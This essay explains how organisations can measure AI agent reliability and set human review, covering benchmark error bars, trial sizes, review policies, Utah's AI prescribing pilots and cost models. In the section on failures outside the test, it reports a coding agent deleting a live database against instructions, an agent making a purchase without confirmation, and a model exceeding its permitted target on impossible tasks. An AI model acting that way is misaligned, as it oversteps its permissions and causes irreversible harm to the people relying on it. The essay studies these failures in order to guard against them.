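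Their claim that reliability has lagged behind accuracy has a similar weakness, because it depends on how improvement is measured. Claude 3 Haiku, the least capable model, has an average accuracy of 16.7% but a reliability score of 0.69, partly because it fails so consistently. The agent ranked first for reliability scores 74.6% and 0.87, so its accuracy is more than four times as high but its reliability is only about a quarter higher. Measured by distance from a perfect score, however, its failure rate is 70% lower and its unreliability is 58% lower, so the two improvements are much closer in size.

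The evidence for a lag is stronger for consistency alone. GPT-5.5 was nearly twice as accurate as GPT-5.2 on GAIA, but its outcome consistency was almost no higher. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

On CORE-Bench, in contrast, the more accurate agents were also more consistent, both in their results and in how many tokens they used. The comparison covered only five agents, all from one company and run in one scaffold. Their average success rate was 93%, so outcome consistency could not have been below about 0.74. The result supports the view that consistency follows from very high accuracy, but it is weak evidence about agents that succeed 60% or 80% of the time.

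The same study found that an agent with a near-perfect benchmark score still needed human help in about a quarter of sessions on a practical task. GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting scored 97.4% on CORE-Bench. Five researchers then used it in 25 sessions to reproduce results from 20 published papers. The agent finished 19 sessions without help. In the other six, a person stepped in, with anything from a small suggestion to a complete change of direction. Some of these problems may not have been the agent's fault, because the papers were not all known to be reproducible. The agent was still very useful, since working without it took about 2.1 times as long.

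In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that high-stakes autonomous work would no longer need separate reliability tests once accuracy reached 99.9% to 99.999%, or between one failure in 1,000 jobs and one in 100,000. They doubt a straight-line projection of their own data, which would bring agents to perfect reliability in three years, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. No one has shown that this pattern holds for agents, and the newest model they tested dates from May 2026, before Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

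### Two agents that succeed 95% of the time

Even 99.9% accuracy would not be enough if the remaining failures were ruinous. Suppose Agents G and H each succeed on 95% of jobs. When they fail, they usually stop or produce an unusable result, but some failures break a rule. Assume a minor violation costs $50 to fix and a severe one costs $100,000.

| | Agent G | Agent H |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 95% |
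| Jobs with a minor violation (weight 0.25) | 4% | 0% |
| Jobs with a severe violation (weight 1) | 0% | 1% |
| Safety score | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Cost of violations per 10,000 jobs | $20,000 | $10 million |

The agents have the same success rate and the same safety score, but Agent H's violations cost 500 times as much. The safety score doesn't reflect this difference because the framework weights one severe violation the same as four minor ones. An organisation can choose weights that match its own costs, but even an accurate average could combine thousands of harmless slips with one loss the organisation can't survive.

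A readiness assessment needs a separate limit on severe failures, such as no more than one in 100,000 jobs. Rabanser and colleagues likewise recommend treating safety as a fixed requirement that a good score elsewhere can't offset. In aviation, the target is at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

A short test can easily miss such failures. Agent H would get through 100 test jobs without a severe violation about 37% of the time, and a rarer fault would be even harder to find.

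In the τ-bench results, violations became much less common but not much less severe. Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* implies that the 2024 model broke a rule on 64% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.70. For GPT-5.5, the figures are 6.4% and 0.60. The most common violations across all models were financial errors, such as a wrong charge or refund.

The severity figures are rough. GPT-5.5's percentages are consistent with three runs of each task rather than five. If there were three, 6.4% represents only about five violations. The severity figures also depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, a much older model than some of those it was judging. GPT-4o was told to rate the exposure of personal data at 6 to 8 out of 10, which the team's scoring converts to medium severity, but a hospital would probably choose a higher weight.

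### Failures outside the test

Some documented failures are far more serious than a wrong refund. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding agent from Replit that deleted a live company database in 2025 despite instructions not to. The same year, OpenAI's computer-use agent Operator bought a dozen eggs for $31 without asking the user to confirm. That purchase did little harm, but an agent that skips confirmation could also make a much larger payment.

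The paper argues that its measures could have revealed both weaknesses before release. For example, testers could have reworded the instruction not to delete the database and checked whether the agent still obeyed. This is plausible, but the team did not test either product. The airline benchmark could not have exposed the Replit failure, because it has no live company database to delete. A useful test has to include the dangerous actions the agent could take in real use, on a copy of the system where they do no harm.

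An evaluation should also include tasks that the agent can't complete within its permissions, since these give it a reason to exceed those permissions. OpenAI built such a test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

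This is a large improvement, and it shows that developers can reduce a dangerous behaviour before agents succeed at every task. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts, so it's unclear how far above zero the true rate could be. If there were 100 attempts, a true rate of up to about 3% would still be compatible with the result.

A safety result can also depend heavily on the safeguards in place during the test. On computer-use tasks that OpenAI chose to provoke misbehaviour, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad outcomes was 22.0% without automatic review of its actions and 4.3% with it. For Astra, review reduced the rate from 2.4% to 1.8%. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so the rates would be lower in ordinary work.

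For the most serious failures, restricting an agent's permissions is more dependable than relying on a low measured failure rate. A coding agent with access only to a copy of the database can't delete the original, even if it ignores its instructions.

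## Setting a reliability target and the human review it needs

Restricted permissions can rule out some failures. For the rest, an organisation first has to decide how many it can accept and set a reliability target, such as handling 99% of refunds correctly. It then has to show that the agent meets the target and choose which cases a person checks.

### How many cases a target requires

Suppose an agent handles n independent cases without a failure. If its true success rate were R, the chance of such a clean record would be R^n. The trial supports a success rate of at least R, at 95% confidence, if that chance is 5% or less. The number of cases needed is therefore

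n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent meets a 99% reliability target takes 299 cases with no failures. A 99.9% target takes about 3,000. Dividing 3 by the failure rate that the target allows gives a quick approximation. Each failure in the trial raises the number of cases needed.

| Target | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
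| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

Before the trial starts, the organisation has to choose how many cases to run and how many failures to allow. If it instead adds cases after each failure until the agent passes, a bad agent gets several chances to pass by luck.

A trial that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% meets a 99% target but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a failure. Even at 99.9%, the chance is 74%. A larger trial that allows a few failures requires more human review but rejects fewer good agents.

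### The margin of error in a published score

Benchmark scores are based on limited samples too. According to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the standard error of a score s on n pass-or-fail tasks is

√(s(1 − s) / n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0. The standard error is 4.7 points, so the interval runs from about 32% to 51%. Anthropic averaged five runs, which probably makes the real interval a little narrower. For Claude Fable 5's 86.0% on about 360 OSWorld-Verified tasks, the standard error is 1.8 points and the interval is about 82% to 90%.

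These intervals are calculated as if the benchmark's tasks were a random sample from a larger set of similar tasks. They don't account for differences between the benchmark and the buyer's work, which can matter far more than sampling error. For example, Fable 5 completed 36.1% of OSWorld 2.0, about 46 points below the bottom of its interval on the older test.

Miller recommends comparing two models task by task, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both and some of the random variation cancels out. Fable 5.1 led Claude Opus 5 by 2.1 points on OSWorld 2.0. With one run each, the standard error of that difference would be about 6.7 points if the models had taken separate sets of tasks, and about 4.7 points in a task-by-task comparison if their results had a correlation of 0.5. The lead is well within the margin of error either way.

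The usual formula also works badly on small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that, in simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. After 20 successes in 20 runs, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the agent could never fail. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from 84% to 100% for the same result. The two methods give almost the same interval for the 41.7% score. The choice between them matters most for short trials with few failures, which are common when an organisation tests an agent for deployment.

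### Repeated runs and tuned systems

An organisation can't reach 299 cases by running 30 jobs ten times each. If an agent succeeded in all 300 runs, the result would support a 99% success rate if every job carried the same small risk of failure on every run. But if the agent always succeeds on some kinds of job and always fails on others, the trial contains only 30 independent cases and supports a rate of 90.5%. A perfect record is consistent with both situations, so the cautious figure is 90.5%.

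Repeated runs reduce the error from chance differences between runs of the same task, but not the error from the choice of tasks. In one of Miller's examples, with task difficulty spread evenly, running every task twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Different cases can also be too alike to count as independent evidence. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times what the simple formula gave. Similarly, 1,000 refund requests about the same faulty kettle provide much less evidence than 1,000 requests about different products.

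Cases that developers used to tune a system can't also provide the final evidence of its reliability. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 100 cases, and each prompt has a true success rate of 90%. If the results are independent, the best prompt will score about 95% on average, just by luck. Its expected score on 100 new cases is still 90%.

### Choosing the cheapest review that meets the target

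In September 2026 the company Scale AI released a framework called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), which applies these rules to an agent and its human reviewers together. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, describe a procedure that works as follows:

1. The organisation defines success for the workflow. The definition can cover how the agent did the work as well as the final answer.
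2. It runs the agent on representative cases and splits the cases into two groups.
3. It uses the first group to find the cheapest oversight policy that meets the reliability target.
4. It freezes that policy and tests it on the second group. The policy qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target.

If the policy fails, the organisation has to test any adjusted version on new cases. Cases from the same patient or customer, including any repeated runs of them, have to count as one cluster in the statistical analysis.

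In symbols, the third step is to

minimise C(π) subject to R(π) ≥ Y and ρ(L(π)) ≤ B

Here π is an oversight policy, C is its expected cost per case, R is the share of cases that end correctly after any review, and Y is the target for R. The optional second condition limits harm. In it, L is the loss from failures, ρ measures the risk of that loss, such as by averaging the worst 1% of cases, and B is the most risk the organisation will accept.

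The simplest policy accepts a finished result if the agent's stated confidence is above a threshold, and sends the rest to a person. Its reliability and cost are

R = xg + (1 − x)w

C = k + (1 − x)r

where x is the share of cases accepted without review, g is the share of those that are correct, w is the share of reviewed cases that end correctly, k is the cost of a run and r is the cost of a review. Raising the threshold lowers x, which increases the cost. If the agent's confidence is informative, it also raises g.

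The organisation can recalculate the policy from the saved runs if the target or the cost of review changes, but it needs new runs if the agent changes.

### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agents on 750 clinical audits, using half the cases to choose policies and half to qualify them. In one kind of audit, the agent searches a patient's record to determine whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answers yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and states its confidence.

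The team set a target of 76% and assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of the cases sent to them. The table compares two agents whose accuracy on the first group differed by one case. The accuracy of accepted results is calculated from the published figures.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Discrimination of stated confidence | 0.60 | 0.68 |
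| Cases sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of results accepted without review | 78% | 84% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lower 95% bound | 79.7% | 82.6% |

GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review because its confidence separated correct audits from wrong ones less well. Ranking the models by accuracy would not have shown this difference in staff time.

But the amount of review needed at a single target can be misleading. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, yet Qwen needed human review for 61.9% of cases and MiniMax for only 33.9%. Qwen reported a limited set of confidence values, so the available thresholds were far apart, and the chosen one gave much higher reliability than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro used so few values that it met the target only when a person reviewed every case.

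The separate test matters because a policy can reach the target by luck on the group used to choose it. To allow for this, the team aimed five points above the target when choosing each policy. Across a range of targets, 95% of the policies chosen with this margin qualified on the second group, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

The 76% target is modest, only about three points above what the two agents achieved alone. Even when it met this target, Claude Sonnet 5 would have passed about 43 wrong audits out of 375 without human review. That might be acceptable for a first look at old records, but hardly for decisions about treatment. At an 85% target, every system sent more than 90% of cases to people. No system could reach a target above 90%, because the reviewers were assumed to be right only 90% of the time.

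No reviewers took part in the study, so that assumption carries much of the result.

| Assumed success of reviewers | Review needed, GPT-5.4 | Review needed, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

With perfect reviewers, the gap between the agents almost disappears. Real reviewers may also do worse than usual on cases that are difficult for an agent, or accept its answer too readily. Chatrath and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone. An organisation should therefore test its reviewers too, for example by mixing results with known errors into their work.

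Scale AI sells data and evaluation services, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies that benchmark scores are not enough. Its team also built the clinical benchmark it used. However, the team reported a result that weakened its own case. It had expected that sending every "indeterminate" verdict to a person would waste reviewers' time, but combining this rule with a confidence threshold for the other verdicts required slightly less review on average than using confidence alone (48.9% against 53.0%). Organisations should test simple rules like this alongside the agent's confidence.

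### How organisations review agents in practice

Few organisations use such a formal procedure. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners about 86 agents in pilot or production use. Of the 60 practitioners who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps without supervision on OSWorld 2.0, so the benchmark tests a level of autonomy that few of these organisations allowed.

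Human checking was also the most common way to evaluate agents, used by 74% of respondents. Only 31 people answered that question, so the 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 86%. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no fixed set of test cases and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions.

Some teams used a policy much like the one in the clinical study. An AI judge rated its confidence in each response, and experts received the low-confidence cases plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample is essential because, without it, experts would never see mistakes in responses the judge was confident about. Other teams limited what the agent could do. One agent that investigated software incidents could write reports for engineers but not change the live system.

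The study ended in November 2025, and today's agents may work for longer between checks. Its respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks and had brought an agent to at least the pilot stage. The study therefore describes how working deployments were built, but can't show that frequent review made them work.

### Reducing review in stages

Utah's medical pilots are a more recent example, in which human review decreases as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026 the startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. Patients upload photographs and their medical history, and the system recommends a treatment.

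In Utah's pilot of AI acne prescribing, a physician checks each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second stage, the AI issues prescriptions and physicians review them afterwards. This stage covers the first 500 prescriptions according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026), but roughly the next 500 patients according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Physicians then check a weekly sample, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

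If physicians found no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the result would support the claim that at least 97.0% of prescriptions are safe. Finding none in 500 cases would raise that figure to 99.4%. If one prescription in 1,000 caused serious harm, the first 500 would still have a 61% chance of including no such case. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but KSL's report doesn't include the results.

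The pilot relies on these numbers and on errors doing limited harm. It covers only mild to moderate acne and treatments applied to the skin, and severe cases go to a doctor. Patients check in weekly, and those who don't improve move to a clinician. Reviewing a prescription after it is issued is reasonable for a cream the patient can stop using, but would be much less suitable for a drug whose first dose could do lasting damage.

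A weekly sample can also take time to reveal a new problem. If an update raised the error rate to 2% and physicians checked 20 cases a week, they would have a 33% chance of seeing an error in any week. On average, they would find the first one in three weeks.

A separate Utah pilot, run by a company called Legion, sets numerical conditions for reducing review. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of its first 250 requests, which they check in advance, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they check afterwards. Review then continues on monthly random samples. Passing the 99% threshold does not establish 99% reliability, because a trial with nine disagreements in 1,000 would pass but only support a true agreement rate of at least about 98.4%. The pilot also grades the AI against the physician's judgment, and both could be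 wrong.

Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, remained in dispute even with full review. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board recommended suspending the pilot in April 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal. The dispute was partly about what would happen later, so an organisation should agree the conditions for each reduction in review before the first stage begins.

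### Putting the measures into one cost

An organisation can choose between agents and oversight policies by estimating what each would cost per job:

expected cost = nk + vr + th + Σ s_j c_j

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n, k | Average number of runs per job, and the cost of a run |
| v, r | Average number of reviews per job, and the cost of a review |
| t, h | Share of jobs that a person ends up doing, and the cost of doing one by hand |
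| s_j, c_j | Share of jobs with a silent failure of type j, and the damage each one does |

The cost to beat is h, which should include the damage from people's own mistakes. The separate limit on severe failures still applies.

Each measure affects a different part of the total. A higher first-attempt success rate reduces both t and s. Retries increase n and usually reduce t, but they can increase s when the verifier accepts wrong results. Severity determines c. Error recovery prevents some failures within a run. If an agent's confidence distinguishes good results from bad ones, reviewers can find the same number of errors with fewer reviews.

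The table applies the formula to three jobs with invented but plausible costs.

| Job and policy | Runs | Review | Work by hand | Silent failures | Total | Entirely by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research memo, one attempt | $5 | $45 | $68 | $8 | $126 | $240 |
| Research memo, one retry | $6 | $58 | $32 | $11 | $108 | $240 |
| Refund, Agent J | $0.20 | $0 | $0.05 | $1.20 | $1.45 | $5 |
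| Refund, Agent K | $0.20 | $0 | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.80 | $5 |
| Data change, unattended | $40 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,040 | $2,000 |
| Data change, checked | $40 | $300 | $36 | $1,000 | $1,376 | $2,000 |
| Data change, checked, with backup | $40 | $400 | $36 | $10 | $486 | $2,000 |

### A reviewed research memo

The agent writes an acceptable memo 70% of the time, and an analyst reads every memo. The analyst accepts all the good ones, and catches and rewrites 95% of the bad ones. Each bad memo the analyst misses costs $500.

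First-attempt success matters most here because rewriting is the largest cost. Raising it from 70% to 80% would save about $25 a memo. The analyst can also return a rejected memo with comments. If the second attempt succeeds half the time, this saves another $18 compared with rewriting the memo immediately. Because a retry requires another run and another review, it is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 25%. The severity of errors has little effect on the choice because the analyst catches most of them. If the reading took three hours instead of 45 minutes, the review would cost $180 and the agent would no longer save money.

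### Unattended refunds

Agent J handles 97% of refund requests correctly, passes 1% to staff and gets 2% wrong without anyone noticing. Agent K handles 93.5% correctly, passes 6% to staff and gets 0.5% wrong without anyone noticing. A wrong refund costs $60 on average, and passing a request to staff costs much less, so Agent K costs little more than half as much per request despite its lower success rate.

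The organisation could also have staff check the 10% of Agent J's results with the lowest confidence, at $1.50 each. If those results contained 60% of the wrong refunds, the total would fall from $1.45 to $0.94. If the confidence scores did not discriminate between right and wrong results, the same checks would find only 10% of the wrong refunds, and the total would rise to $1.49.

The agent can retry a decision freely if the payment software releases the money only once. Capping each refund and the daily total limits the loss if customers find a way to mislead the agent and use it repeatedly.

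This job also suits a proper trial, in which the agent proposes refunds while staff make the real decisions. To support a claim that the silent failure rate is below 0.5%, the organisation needs about 600 varied cases with no silent failures, and it may be able to collect that many within weeks.

### An irreversible data change

In the third job, an agent merges duplicate customer records and permanently deletes the old ones. It makes a damaging mistake on 2% of jobs, and each mistake costs $500,000. To match the cost of doing the job by hand, the agent would need a failure rate below about 0.4%, so a 98% success rate is far too low for unattended use. Showing that the agent meets this target would take more than 760 independent trials without a failure, run on copies of the data.

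If an engineer checks the change beforehand and catches nine out of ten mistakes, the average cost falls below $2,000. The policy could still be unacceptable, because each change has a 1 in 500 chance of losing half a million dollars. A company that made 50 such changes a year would have about a 10% annual chance of at least one such loss.

A tested backup costs $100 and improves the result more than any likely increase in the agent's success rate, because it reduces the damage from a mistake to the $5,000 cost of restoring the records. The agent can also prepare the change on a copy, where first-attempt success matters much less because it can discard a bad attempt. The agent's ability to recover from errors matters most during that preparation, which may take hundreds of steps. On the live data, correcting an error after the deletion is too late, so which policy is acceptable depends on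 how severe the error would be.

### The remaining use of the headline score

The headline score is mainly useful for deciding which agents to test, and it doesn't appear in the cost formula. An agent that completes 13% of realistic office jobs is unlikely to be worth a trial for unattended work, while agents at 40% and 42% are both worth one. The organisation can also base its starting value for first-attempt success on the score, if the benchmark resembles its work and reports complete jobs instead of partial credit. It can then use that value to estimate how many cases its trial will need and how much work its staff will have to redo.

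It can also test whether the decision depends on that estimate. For the research memo with one attempt, the agent saves money at any first-attempt success rate above about 25%, so a rough benchmark score may be enough to justify a reviewed trial. For the unattended data change, the agent breaks even only above 99.6%, and a benchmark of 108 or 360 tasks is too small to establish a rate that high.
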